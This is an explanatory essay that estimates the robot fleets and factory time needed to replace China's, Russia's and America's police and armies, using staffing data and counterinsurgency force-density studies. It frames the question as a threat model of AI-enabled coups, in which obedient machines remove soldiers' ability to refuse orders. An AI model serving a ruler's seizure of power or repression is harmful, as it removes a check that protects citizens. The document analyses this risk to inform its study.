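# How many robots would it take to replace a country's police and army, and could industry build them?

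## What replacing a security force would mean, and how to calculate the fleet

A country's security forces are its police, its armed forces and its paramilitary forces (armed units organised like soldiers but used mostly at home). People still do most of the work, though drones and robots have taken over parts of it. No single study establishes how many machines it would take to replace all of these people in China, Russia or the United States, or how many years factories would need to build that many. But both numbers can be roughly estimated from staffing records, production figures and two short formulas.

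### Why the number matters

No ruler can police a country alone. The political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote in "On Violence" that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers, and that only robot soldiers could change this. Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) opens with the passage. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the argument at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, so power is spread over many people who can withhold their help. If machines loyal to one person did this work, that person would no longer depend on them.

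Governments depend on their security forces in two ways, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). First, a government cannot antagonise these forces too much, or harm the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Second, units or individuals can refuse particular orders. In Madagascar in October 2025, after more than two weeks of street protests, officers of an army unit called CAPSAT urged the security forces to refuse orders to shoot at protesters. President Andry Rajoelina left the country the next day, according to the opposition leader quoted in DW's *Madagascar* (2025). CAPSAT runs personnel, logistics and technical services and is not a combat unit. The same unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power by backing a revolt in 2009. Human Rights Watch (2012) lists older cases in which troops would not fire on the public,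 including the failed Soviet coup of 1991 and the falls of Slobodan Milosevic in Serbia and Hosni Mubarak in Egypt.

Refusal by security forces seems to be an important check on rulers, though not the only one. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth collected 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 with goals such as toppling a regime or ending an occupation. Where the regime cracked down violently, large-scale defections by its security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that the causal claim is tentative, because the data record each campaign only in its peak year. Soldiers may also desert a regime because it is already losing. Defections occurred in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones, so many regimes lost even though their forces stayed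 loyal.

Machines would remove this check only if their software obeyed the ruler, and counting machines can't tell us whether it would. Davidson said in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that American military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and very unlikely to help a president seize power, but that current law might allow robot soldiers programmed simply to follow the commander in chief. Software could also be made to refuse such orders. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its AI model Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

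Counting the robots needed can show whether a ruler could feasibly replace a security force with them. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) argues that leaders now keep their supporters by providing them with goods, and that a leader who could oppress people cheaply and reliably would have less reason to provide them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a possible result, in which a dictator's automated army and police put down every uprising. Once the software exists, this is a near-term worry if the fleet takes three years to build, but if it takes thirty, other people have a long time to notice and object.

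### Three goals that need different fleets

"Replacing a security force" can mean several projects, and they differ a great deal in size.

The most modest goal is to help human forces, for example with drones that search for suspects or vehicles that carry supplies. People still make the arrests and fire the weapons, so they can still refuse. Such a fleet can be any size, and it makes more sense to count it by task than by employee. Its main political value to a ruler is that a smaller, more carefully chosen group of loyalists could do the work of a large force.

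A more ambitious goal is to replace the internal security forces, meaning the police and paramilitary forces but not the regular army. The machines have to patrol, guard buildings, make arrests and control crowds across the whole country. The ruler no longer needs human police but still needs the army to stay in its barracks, and in Madagascar the unit that changed sides was from the army.

Replacing the army too would remove that last dependence, but this goal is the hardest to quantify. The size of a police force is at least partly related to the amount of work at home, while the army a country needs depends on whom it might fight, and an enemy would destroy many of the machines. A count of robot bodies also leaves out missiles, ships and aircraft, which provide much of an army's strength. A ruler who only wanted to keep power might stop well short of replacing the army, since coups have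 succeeded with a few battalions.

Four types of machine could make up these fleets. A drone is an aircraft with no one aboard, and an uncrewed ground vehicle is its wheeled or tracked equivalent. Both are steered by a remote operator or software. A quadruped is a four-legged robot, often called a robot dog, that can manage stairs and rubble that stop most wheeled vehicles. A humanoid has a human-like body, usually with two arms and two legs, so it can in principle use the same doors, cars and tools as people. The types are poor substitutes for one another. For example, a small drone can watch a street, and can kill if armed, but it can't search a flat or put a suspect in a car.

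Counting the hardware means making the large assumption that software able to do the work exists. Davidson and colleagues wrote in the Forethought report in April 2025 that robots able to match humans at all tasks would require significant technological progress. Remote control doesn't remove the need for this software, because a million robots with a million human operators would still take a million people, each of whom could refuse an order. The hardware count therefore covers only how many robots would be needed if the software were ready, and how soon factories could supply them.

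### The fleet formula

On an ordinary day, a police force of 1,000 has fewer than 1,000 officers on the street, because officers sleep, fall ill, take holidays and attend training. Police planners measure this with a "relief factor", the number of employees it takes to keep one position staffed. Dolly (2025) calculates one in *Right People, Right Place, Right Time*, written for the National Policing Institute, an American research organisation. Covering one eight-hour shift every day of the year takes 2,912 hours. An officer paid for 2,080 hours may be on duty for only about 1,600 of them, so the shift takes 1.82 employees. Covering all three shifts in a day takes 5.46. A position staffed around the clock is a *filled post*, and it takes roughly five full-time employees.

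Liebert and Miller (2001), in *Staffing Analysis Workbook for Jails*, use the same reasoning for places that never close. They count in hours instead of shifts, because some jails run eight-hour shifts and others ten or twelve. Counting in hours also suits machines, which have no shifts, and it leads to this formula:

fleet = headcount × (hours worked per person per year ÷ 8,760) × machines per filled post ÷ availability

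or, in symbols,

F = N × (h ÷ 8,760) × m ÷ a

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so multiplying the headcount N by the bracket gives the number of filled posts. The term m is the number of machines that must be working to do the job of one person on duty. Availability, a, is the share of the time a machine is working rather than charging, in repair or in transit. A robot that works for two hours and then charges for two has an availability of 50%, before counting time lost to repairs.

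A hypothetical force of 1,000 officers who each work 1,750 hours a year can keep 200 posts filled around the clock. If one machine can do the work of a post and each machine is available half the time, the fleet is 400. If a post takes five machines, perhaps two drones, a ground vehicle and two humanoids, the fleet is 2,000. The *replacement ratio*, the number of machines in the fleet for each employee replaced, is 0.4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

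The ratio can fall below one because a robot can keep working after an officer's shift would end. A robot that worked continuously would cover the hours of five officers, and this factor of five is the *shift discount*. Davidson and colleagues use the same factor for AI systems that run on computers day and night. At 50% availability, a robot works the hours of only two and a half officers.

Of the four inputs, m is by far the least certain. Headcounts and working hours are on record, and engineers can measure availability. Nobody has measured how many machines it takes to do a police officer's job, and the answer surely varies from post to post. Liebert and Miller decline to recommend even a ratio of staff to inmates, because no single ratio has fitted every jail, even among jails of the same size. They also treat cameras and sensors as a supplement to jail staff, never a substitute, because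 supervising inmates means being able to step in. That is a reason to doubt that cheap machines that only watch would lower m much. Desk work could lower it, however. Dolly notes that staff who are not sworn officers can handle records, data entry and some investigations, and software might do much of that without a robot.

### When the whole force must act at once

The shift discount depends on the work being spread evenly over the day and the year, but even ordinary policing is uneven. Calls to the Seattle police in 2014 were lowest at around 5 am and highest between 2 and 5 pm, according to the City of Seattle's *SPD Staffing*. A human force can roster more officers for the afternoon, but a fleet has to be large enough for the busiest hour. If that hour needs 50% more posts than the average, the invented force needs 300 posts and 600 machines instead of 400. The fleet can be somewhat smaller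 than that because the machines can charge at night, when demand is low.

In a riot the discount can disappear. The police chief cancels all leave and puts everyone on the street, and 1,000 officers on duty at once can only be matched by 1,000 machines working at once. The hours term drops out of the formula:

F = N × m ÷ a

With one machine per officer and 50% availability, the fleet is now 2,000 machines, five times the routine figure. With five machines per officer, it is 10,000.

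These figures are on the high side for a short emergency. With some warning, operators can charge every machine and put off maintenance. If that raises availability to 90% for a few hours, about 1,100 machines match the 1,000 officers. Once a riot has lasted a few days, tired officers will be working in shifts, perhaps with half of them on duty at any time. Then 1,000 machines are enough even at 50% availability. Soldiers in the field are on hand day and night for months, and nobody can put off maintenance for that long, so it is safer not to reduce the estimate for an army to account for shifts.

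### How long factories would need

If factories turn out Q machines a year and output stays flat, a fleet of F takes F ÷ Q years. Output of a new product usually grows, though. Suppose that it starts at Q a year and doubles every T years (T is the *doubling time*). The total built after t years is then (Q × T ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t÷T) − 1), where ln 2 is about 0.693. Setting this equal to F and solving for t gives the build time:

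t = T × log₂(1 + F × ln 2 ÷ (Q × T))

In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, the physicist Albert Bartlett calculated how soon a fixed stock of a resource runs out when consumption keeps growing. A book review from the American Physical Society gives the solved equation. The same equation applies here, with the fleet in place of the coal or oil in the ground and factory output in place of consumption.

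Now suppose the invented force has a million officers and industry starts by building 100,000 suitable machines a year, all for the state.

| Fleet | Flat output | Output doubles every 3 years | Output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 (routine work, one machine per post) | 4 years | 2.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 2 million (routine work at five per post, or everyone at once at one per officer) | 20 years | 7.5 years | 3.9 years |
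| 10 million (everyone at once, five per officer) | 100 years | 13.8 years | 6.1 years |

The largest fleet is 25 times the smallest, but if production doubles every year, it takes only about three times as long to build. So when growth is fast, a bad guess at m affects the build time less than the fleet size. The doubling time matters about as much as the size of the fleet, and it is easy to assume one that is too short. If production doubles every year for 6.1 years, factories end up making seven million machines a year, 70 times what they started with.

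A finished fleet also needs replacement machines. The number needed each year is the fleet size divided by a machine's service life, plus attrition, meaning the machines lost early to damage, capture, breakdown or wear. If machines last five years and a further 10% are lost each year, a fleet of two million needs 600,000 new machines a year to stay the same size. The flat-output column of the table is therefore too optimistic. At those rates, 100,000 machines a year can sustain a fleet of at most about 333,000, so even the smallest fleet in the table would never be complete. Replacement is less of an obstacle when output grows. If the fleet loses 30% a year from the start, which is pessimistic for new machines, reaching two million takes 4.3 years instead of 3.9 when output doubles every year, and 10.2 instead of 7.5 when it doubles every three years.

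## How many people the forces of China, Russia and the United States employ

China's police and paramilitary forces employ about 3.7 million people, Russia's about 1.1 million and America's about 900,000. Full-time soldiers bring the totals to roughly 5.7 million, 2.6 million and 2.2 million. The fleet formula uses these headcounts as N. The American numbers are the most reliable. China keeps its police numbers secret, and the figure for Russia's army is a legal maximum, so the real number may well be lower.

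### China: 2 million police, or 3.2 million

The usual figure for China's regular police, 2 million, dates back to at least 2011. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, had 1.6 million staff in 2002 and 2 million in 2011, according to Zenz's written testimony to the US Congress, *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs* (2018). The political scientist Minxin Pei still gives about 2 million in The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024). The force may have stopped growing, but it is also quite possible that outsiders have had no newer figure to quote, because even the number of serving officers is a state secret, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Seek Truth from Facts*.

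Chen Yixin, a senior party security official, put China's whole "political-legal" system at close to 2.7 million officials and law enforcement staff, according to China Leadership Monitor's *The CCP's Domestic Security Taskmaster*. That total includes courts, prosecutors and prisons as well as the police, which suggests that China has roughly 2 million police at most, or not many more.

The size of China's police force depends more on who is counted than on the year of the figure. Chinese cities also hire auxiliary police, contract workers who often wear the same uniforms as regular officers. *The Chinese Police Organization at Home and Abroad* (Scoggins 2024) describes them as the bottom rung of policing, badly paid and easy to dismiss. Many direct pedestrians at junctions or staff small police kiosks, and some harass or beat dissidents. At the end of 2024 China had more than 1.2 million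 auxiliaries, 46% of its frontline police, according to ministry data summarised by Chinascope. That implies about 2.6 million frontline staff, including about 1.4 million regular officers.

It seems right to count China's auxiliary police, because they share the dangerous work. Official figures in Bernama's *China Records 12.8 Pct Drop In Criminal Cases* (2026) show that 210 police officers and 142 auxiliaries died on duty in 2025. With 2 million officers and 1.2 million auxiliaries, that is 10 or 11 deaths per 100,000 officers and about 12 per 100,000 auxiliaries. Counting the auxiliaries raises the police total by 60%, to 3.2 million. Chinascope reports that the ministry also plans to turn some auxiliaries into civil servants by 2027, so the official number of police could rise without any more people doing police work.

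Two further groups are harder to add. City enforcement officers, or *chengguan*, enforce urban regulations, for example by fining and removing unlicensed street vendors, and sometimes patrol public places. They also have civilian assistants. *Police Civilianization and the Production of Underclass Violence* (2018) describes violent clashes between these assistants and vendors in Guangzhou. Grid workers each watch over a small zone of a city, reading surveillance data and calling in help when needed. Zenz cites an estimate of 86,000 people in grid work in the city of Urumqi alone. But Urumqi is the capital of Xinjiang, where policing is exceptionally heavy, and the 86,000 include regular police and volunteers. Scaling that number up nationally would overstate the total and count many police twice, so the table below leaves out both groups.

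China's main paramilitary force is the People's Armed Police, which puts down riots and fights terrorism. Published estimates of its size range from 500,000 to as many as 1.5 million. The lowest comes from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London. *Back to the Basics* (Mei and Blasko, 2024) traces the sources of other estimates. The Pentagon's figure of 660,000 comes from a 2006 Chinese white paper, but since 2015 the force has lost its gold-mine, forest and hydroelectric units and gained the coast guard. Scoggins, who gives the highest estimate, still lists forests and gold mines among the force's duties, so that number probably predates the reorganisation. The IISS figure is also an educated guess, but it looks like the best one.

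The size of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, is much less disputed. The government has put it at 2 million since 2019, the IISS estimates 2,035,000, and the Pentagon gave 2.185 million in 2023. Mei and Blasko suspect that the Pentagon included uniformed civilians, who are not on active duty. China also has a part-time militia of about 8 million on paper, whose training is very uneven.

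### Russia: a police force with a fifth of its posts empty

A presidential decree allows Russia's Interior Ministry, which runs the ordinary police, to employ up to 938,000 people. The minister, Vladimir Kolokoltsev, said the ministry was 212,000 officers short in 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Calls for Ukraine War Veterans to Fill Russia's Police Staffing Shortages*. That leaves 726,000 staff. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Faces Major Police Shortage as Vacancies Reach Up to 40%* gives the same total, or 497 per 100,000 people against a target of 642. UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian outlet and has reason to emphasize Russian weakness, but the vacancy numbers come from the minister.

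The shortage has been getting worse. In early 2025 Kolokoltsev reported 172,000 vacancies, 33,000 more than a year before (Goble, 2025, *Putin's Police State Increasingly a State Without Enough Police*). During 2025, 80,000 officers left and the ministry hired 58,000, a net loss of 22,000. Vacancies rose by 40,000, so either the ministry also added posts or the two counts cover different things. Low pay is a large part of the cause. A first-year officer in Moscow earns at most half the city's average salary, and the army offers very large signing bonuses. The government has responded by bringing in police units from Central Asia and, in some regions, by working with a Russian nationalist group whose members often have criminal records.

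Russia's paramilitary force, the National Guard, has about 340,000 people. Goble also lists 225,000 in the prison service, 50,000 in the Federal Protective Service, which guards the leadership, and a large but unknown number in the Federal Security Service, the main domestic intelligence agency. Of these, the table includes only the National Guard, because comparable figures for China and the United States are lacking.

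In September 2024 Vladimir Putin raised the legal maximum size of Russia's military to about 2.39 million people, 1.5 million of them soldiers and the rest civilian staff. UNITED24 Media gives a total of just over 3.9 million authorised posts in the military, police, investigative and prison services. Subtracting 938,000 for the Interior Ministry, 340,000 for the National Guard and 225,000 for the prisons leaves about 2.4 million, which fits the legal maximum. The actual number of people may be lower, because some posts may be empty. If the army had as many empty posts as the police, it would have under 1.2 million soldiers.

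### The United States: many agencies, good records

The United States had about 770,000 sworn state and local officers (those with police powers) in 2024, according to the May 2026 update of the Council on Criminal Justice's *Policing* (2021). That is about 30,000 fewer than in 2017, though part of the drop probably comes from changes in which agencies report.

*Federal Law Enforcement Officers, 2023* (Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison, 2026) counted 133,798 full-time US federal officers who could make arrests, carry firearms or both. Nearly half worked for the Department of Homeland Security, including 46,047 at Customs and Border Protection. The count leaves out officers stationed overseas and air marshals, and it predates the expansion of immigration enforcement that Congress funded in 2025.

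Even where records are good, the count depends on who is defined as an officer. Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison count 15,522 officers at the Federal Bureau of Prisons in 2023, while *Law Enforcement Officer Recruitment and Retention*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, gives 32,565 for the same year. GAO required arrest authority and permission to carry a firearm, which on paper is the stricter test, but it let each agency decide which of its employees qualified. That probably explains much of the gap. The two sources differ by less than 2% for Customs and Border Protection.

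The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty in its armed forces. Mei and Blasko explain that the 3.4 million total the Pentagon has used also includes reservists and more than 780,000 civilians. They find no American counterpart to the People's Armed Police. The closest equivalent is the National Guard, about 430,000 mostly part-time soldiers whom state governors can call out in a riot or a disaster. The totals here exclude them because most have other jobs.

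### The three countries side by side

The rates below use populations of 1.4 billion for China, 146 million for Russia and 340 million for the United States.

| Force | People | Per 100,000 inhabitants | Date and source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: regular police | 2 million | 143 | 2024, The Diplomat | Fair: a round number unchanged since 2011 |
| China: auxiliary police | 1.2 million | 86 | End of 2024, Chinascope | Fair: ministry data at second hand |
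| China: People's Armed Police | 500,000 | 36 | 2024, IISS in Mei and Blasko | Poor: other claims reach 1.5 million |
| China: armed forces | 2.035 million | 145 | 2024, IISS in Mei and Blasko | Good: close to the official figure |
| Russia: Interior Ministry | 726,000 | 497 | 2025, UNITED24 Media | Good: based on the minister's figures |
| Russia: National Guard | 340,000 | 233 | 2025, Goble | Fair: a round number from the press |
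| Russia: armed forces | 1.5 million | 1,030 | 2024, presidential decree | Poor: a maximum, in wartime |
| US: state and local officers | 770,000 | 226 | 2024, Council on Criminal Justice | Good: some gaps in reporting |
| US: federal officers | 134,000 | 39 | 2023, Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison | Good: depends on the definition |
| US: active-duty military | 1.3 million | 380 | 2025, Defense Department | Very good: published every quarter |

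Relative to population, China's internal security forces are no larger than America's. China has 264 internal security personnel per 100,000 inhabitants, including auxiliaries and the People's Armed Police. The United States has 266 without any paramilitary force, and Russia has 730.

Goble writes that Russia has two and a half times as many police per head as the United States. This is about right for authorised posts, but the ratio for people actually employed is a little under two. Even that probably overstates the difference, because the Russian figure covers a whole ministry, presumably including office staff, while the American one covers only sworn officers. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (2022) counted 1,214,000 full-time employees of all kinds in American state and local agencies. Adding federal officers brings the American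 figure to roughly 400 per 100,000 people, against Russia's 497.

### How few of them are on the street

Only a minority of the people on a police payroll are on the street at any given moment. In Portland, Oregon, a city of 640,000, the Portland Police Bureau's *PPB Sworn Staffing Report* (2026) lists 811 sworn members in September 2026. Of these, 245 were supervisors, detectives and others above the basic rank, 132 officers had specialised roles, 93 were in training and 27 were on leave. That left 315 patrol officers to answer emergency calls, of whom only about 56 were working at any one time.

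Portland needs 5.6 patrol officers to keep one on the street, close to the 5.46 employees that Dolly calculated for a position staffed around the clock. Counting the many sworn members who do other work, it has more than 14 for each officer on the street. If that second ratio held across the United States, about 53,000 of the country's 770,000 state and local officers would be on patrol at any moment. This is only an illustration, since Portland has about half the national average of officers per resident and other departments may divide the work differently.

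Russia's closest equivalent to the neighbourhood constable is the beat officer, who is responsible for a particular district. There were 44,000 beat officers in 2017 and about 30,000 in 2025, according to official data in Eurasia Daily Monitor's *War Against Ukraine Leaving Russian Police State Without Enough Police*. The 2025 figure is 4% of the ministry's staff. The true number may be lower. According to the same article, 36% of roughly 40,000 posts are vacant, which would leave fewer than 26,000 officers, and the criminologist Ekaterina Khodzhayeva suggests that officials often list people in central offices as beat police. Patrol officers also work on the street, so 4% understates the street-level share, but the patrol service has the worst shortage of all, with 40% of its posts vacant.

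The share of American federal officers who work at street level is also small. Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison found that about 70% mainly investigate crimes and 9% mainly patrol or respond to calls, so only about 12,000 do the work most people associate with police. In China, staffing is thinnest in the countryside. According to Scoggins, a county station might have five officers, who end up working shifts of 24 or even 36 hours.

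### What a headcount cannot show

The number of people employed is a poor guide to the work they do. According to Khodzhayeva, a Russian beat officer breaks up family quarrels and street fights, calms drunken neighbours, keeps track of people with suspended sentences, helps pensioners deal with fraudsters and checks on places that sell alcohol. Chinese police also keep the household register and issue identity cards. When someone protests, they may negotiate, detain the person, offer cash or ask relatives to persuade the person to drop a complaint. A robot fleet of the same size could still be unable to do half of these tasks.

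A headcount also leaves out people who do security work without being on the payroll. Pei estimates that China's domestic political police have only about 100,000 agents, while East Germany's Stasi had 91,000 full-time officers for a far smaller population. At the Stasi's ratio of officers to population, China would need 8.4 million. According to China Leadership Monitor, China manages with so few partly because universities, neighbourhood committees, state-owned companies and a large number of mostly unpaid informants do some of the watching. *China's Surveillance State*, Chinascope's summary of Pei's research, puts informants and other helpers in the tens of millions. A ruler who replaced the 100,000 agents with machines would still depend on these people, unless the machines could also learn what neighbours and colleagues know.

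A ruler would not need to replace everyone these forces now employ. More than a fifth of the posts in Russia's Interior Ministry are empty. As a result, police leave many crimes unregistered, and in some towns near St Petersburg one beat officer does the work that seven used to do. Yet Eurasia Daily Monitor judges that the shortage has affected political repression relatively little, because other agencies do most of it. A ruler who cared only about staying in power might therefore replace the National Guard and the security services first and let ordinary policing decline.

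For armed forces, headcount is an even worse guide to the work. The IISS estimates that only 965,000 of China's 2,035,000 active personnel belong to its ground army. The rest include 252,000 in the navy, 403,000 in the air force and 120,000 in the missile force. Replacing a ship's crew or a missile unit mostly means redesigning the ship or the launcher, so multiplying all 2 million personnel by a number of robots per soldier would give a figure with little meaning.

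## Historical studies of how many enforcers it takes to control a population

Payrolls show how many police and soldiers a government employs, which may be more or fewer than it needs to stay in control. A fleet can also be sized from the country's population. Military researchers have long studied how many troops and police it takes to keep order in a country or put down a revolt. They often express the answer as a force density, the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. Multiplying the force density by a country's population in thousands gives a headcount that can be used as N in the fleet formula.

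The best-known ratio is 20 enforcers per 1,000 residents. In China that would mean 28 million enforcers, about five times its police, paramilitary forces and soldiers combined. But the evidence for this ratio is weak, and it comes from insurgencies and military occupations, which take far more people to control than a country at peace.

### Where the rule of 20 per 1,000 came from

Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, argued that the size of a force should depend on the number of inhabitants, not the number of insurgents. Some troops hunt insurgents, but most protect towns and villages and cut insurgents off from local support, and that work grows with the number of people to protect.

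Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND research institute, counted police, paramilitary forces and soldiers together. The lowest densities, between one and four per 1,000 inhabitants, included those of ordinary American police (2.3), the constabulary in the American zone of postwar Germany (2.2) and a UN mission in Cambodia (2.2), which had no presence outside the large towns. India used 5.7 per 1,000 against Sikh militants in Punjab, and the United States used 6.6 when it intervened in the Dominican Republic in 1965. Britain reached about 20 in Malaya in 1952 and kept about 20 in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years.

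Quinlivan called these cases "suggestive rather than definitive", but they became the basis of a rule. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* credits the article with the conclusion that success takes a force of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. In 2003 Quinlivan updated the analysis for Iraq and estimated that stabilising 25 million people at that density would take 500,000 foreign troops. In 2006 the US Army and Marine Corps gave 20 per 1,000 as the usual minimum in their counterinsurgency manual. The joint manual of 2009 left out the ratio, and by 2014 neither manual mentioned troop density.

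McGrath (2006), in *Boots on the Ground*, found two faults in Quinlivan's arithmetic. Some of the troop numbers looked too high. For example, Quinlivan gave Britain and the Commonwealth close to 40,000 regular soldiers in Malaya, while most sources say about 30,000. Quinlivan also treated local forces inconsistently. Malaya reaches 20 per 1,000 people only if its 71,000 police and special constables count the same as soldiers, but later versions of the rule counted only foreign troops. Requiring 20 foreign soldiers per 1,000 people in addition to local police takes a much larger force than requiring 20 soldiers and police combined.

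McGrath, a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, calculated troop densities for operations from the Philippines in 1899 to Kosovo in 1999. The average was 13.26 per 1,000 residents, including local forces. McGrath recommended that 4.1 of those do police work, because that was the average density of big-city American police departments. Malaya was still above 20, at almost 25 per 1,000 with local forces included. That is higher than in Quinlivan's article, partly because McGrath uses a smaller population.

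An average like this is weak evidence of what an operation needs. McGrath chose only successful operations, so there are no failures to compare them with. The densities also partly reflect how many troops were available. After the Second World War, planners expected to need 56 soldiers per 1,000 people in Austria. The resistance they feared never came, and 11 per 1,000 was enough.

### What the larger studies found

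Later researchers compared successes with failures. *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010), a Pentagon-funded study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), recorded the peak force density in 41 large counterinsurgency campaigns since the Second World War. It then used logistic regression to estimate how the probability of success changed with density. The estimated probability was 50% at 16 per 1,000 and 75% at 40 per 1,000, which is two and a half times as many people.

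This result depends on three choices, and Kneece and colleagues acknowledge that changing any one of them makes it statistically insignificant. They counted a conflict as a success if the government's side did not lose militarily, which includes stalemates and even wars that the insurgents later won politically. They calculated force ratios using the population of the area where the fighting took place, not of the whole country. They also scored several conflicts as indecisive that other researchers had scored as defeats. The scoring worries me most in a sample this small, because different research groups agreed on the outcome of only about a third of the conflicts they had in common.

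 Even the study's own tallies disagree: one counts four losses among the campaigns above 20 per 1,000, and another implies seven.

Steven Goode of the US Army's Center for Army Analysis studied how many troops it takes to stop insurgent violence from rising and then reduce it. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II*, Goode concluded from 42 conflicts that it takes at least 2.8 troops per 1,000 residents, and more where violence is worse. That minimum is only slightly higher than the usual ratio of police to residents in the United States.

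The largest study, Jeffrey Friedman's 2011 analysis of 171 campaigns since the First World War, found no useful threshold. Denser forces did somewhat better in the areas they were trying to control, but their success rate did not jump at 20 per 1,000. In Friedman's model, raising the density from 5 to 80 per 1,000 improved the probability of success by less than 15%.

The Dupuy Institute, which researches military history, counts six large studies that tested whether troop density was linked to the outcome. Three found a link and three, including one by the institute, did not. In the institute's 83 cases, the outcome was linked instead to the number of government troops per insurgent. Governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won. Against broadly popular insurgencies, they won only three-quarters of the time at that ratio and lost every time with five or fewer. If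 this is right, a ruler facing 50,000 armed rebels might need 500,000 troops whether the country had 30 million people or 300 million. Goode and the IDA team rejected such ratios because they did not trust the available counts of insurgents, which is a fair objection because insurgents hide.

Density probably helps, then, but 20 per 1,000 is not a line that separates control from collapse.

### The densities applied to the three countries

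The table uses the same populations as the payroll comparison.

| Basis | Per 1,000 | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goode's minimum | 2.8 | 3.9 million | 410,000 | 950,000 |
| McGrath's average | 13.26 | 18.6 million | 1.9 million | 4.5 million |
| Kneece and colleagues, 50% chance | 16 | 22.4 million | 2.3 million | 5.4 million |
| The rule of 20 | 20 | 28 million | 2.9 million | 6.8 million |
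| Kneece and colleagues, 75% chance | 40 | 56 million | 5.8 million | 13.6 million |
| Actual internal security forces | – | 3.7 million | 1.1 million | 900,000 |
| Actual forces including soldiers | – | 5.7 million | 2.6 million | 2.2 million |

China and the United States each have between 2.6 and 2.7 internal security personnel per 1,000 people, just under Goode's minimum. Adding every full-time soldier brings China to about 4 and the United States to 6.5. Russia would have almost 18, close to the rule of 20, but only if its army is at its legal maximum and is not fighting a war elsewhere.

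All three governments stay in power without enough personnel to meet the rule of 20 across their whole territory. Applying the rule to a whole country assumes that the revolt is everywhere at once. Most revolts cover only part of a country, and Kneece and colleagues counted only the population of the area where the fighting took place. If a revolt broke out in provinces with a tenth of China's people, 20 per 1,000 would mean 2.8 million personnel, and China has that many.

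Russia exceeded 20 enforcers per 1,000 residents in both Chechen wars. It had about 48 per 1,000 in the war of 1994–96 and 91 at the peak of the war of 1999–2004. It could send so many because Chechnya has only about 1% of Russia's population. Controlling all of Russia at 91 per 1,000 would take 13 million people.

### Xinjiang: intensive control without a war

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is a better guide to what a government needs if it wants very tight control but isn't fighting an insurgency. *Policing East Turkistan* (Carrdus, 2023), an explainer from the Uyghur Human Rights Project, gives an estimate of 478 police per 100,000 people in Xinjiang in 2017, including assistant police, compared with 212 in China as a whole. Xinjiang's figure is equivalent to 4.8 per 1,000, less than a quarter of what the rule of 20 calls for. It is about the same as McGrath's figure of 4.9 police officers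 per 1,000 people in New York City, and slightly below the density of Russia's Interior Ministry across the whole country.

The figure of 478 for Xinjiang's police leaves out the People's Armed Police, as well as the police and militia of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state-owned paramilitary farming and industrial enterprise. One estimate puts the People's Armed Police in Xinjiang at 200,000 in 2017. Xinjiang has about 21 million people, so this would bring the total to about 14 per 1,000. However, 200,000 would be 40% of the 500,000 that the IISS estimates for the entire force, which seems too many for a region with about 1.5% of China's population. Carrdus also cites an estimate of up to 30,000 for a provincial contingent. Xinjiang has two contingents, and two of that size would bring the total to between 7 and 8 per 1,000.

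Police numbers were only part of how the authorities achieved this degree of control. They have held an estimated 1.8 million people in detention centres since 2016, close to one in six of the region's Uyghurs and other Turkic people. In 2017 Xinjiang accounted for 20% of all arrests in China. Surveillance there is far more intrusive than elsewhere, and ordinary government departments help the police. A robot fleet that matched only the police headcount would leave out much of this system.

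Policing all of China as densely as Xinjiang would take 6.7 million police, about twice as many as the country has now, including auxiliaries. A ruler might not need that many, because forces can move between provinces. After the unrest of July 2009, the People's Armed Police sent an estimated 30,000 troops to Xinjiang from Henan, Jiangsu and Fujian. Robots could move in the same way, so a fleet could be smaller than the sum of what each province might need on its worst day.

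### Seizing power with a few battalions

Someone who only wants to take power may need far fewer people than any of these studies suggest. Davidson and colleagues argue in the Forethought report that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has 500 to 1,000 soldiers, so a few battalions might be 3,000 people. Replacing each soldier with one machine would take 6,000 machines if half were available at any time. A factory making 100,000 a year could build that many in about three weeks.

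Madagascar's recent history fits the argument. CAPSAT, the army unit that helped install President Rajoelina in 2009 and turned against him in 2025, handles personnel and logistics, so it almost certainly did not outfight the rest of the army. It presumably succeeded because other units joined it or stayed out of the way. The leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup had troops, but the coup failed because the troops would not fire on the public. Obedient robots would have solved that problem, but other units could still have intervened.

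Taking power is a different task from policing a country afterwards. After a successful coup, the existing police and army usually go back to work under the new ruler. A few battalions are enough to seize power because hundreds of thousands of other people then obey, though those people can also stop obeying, as happened to Rajoelina.

In Iraq, the new power couldn't simply take over the old forces. The American-led invasion toppled Saddam Hussein quickly in 2003, but an insurgency followed. By January 2005 the country had 184,500 coalition troops and 124,000 Iraqi security personnel, or about 12 per 1,000 people by McGrath's calculation. During the 2007 surge the total reached 20 per 1,000, according to Kneece and colleagues. A ruler would probably need fewer enforcers than this after a coup at home, since Kneece and colleagues also found that forces mostly from developed countries did worse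 than mostly local ones.

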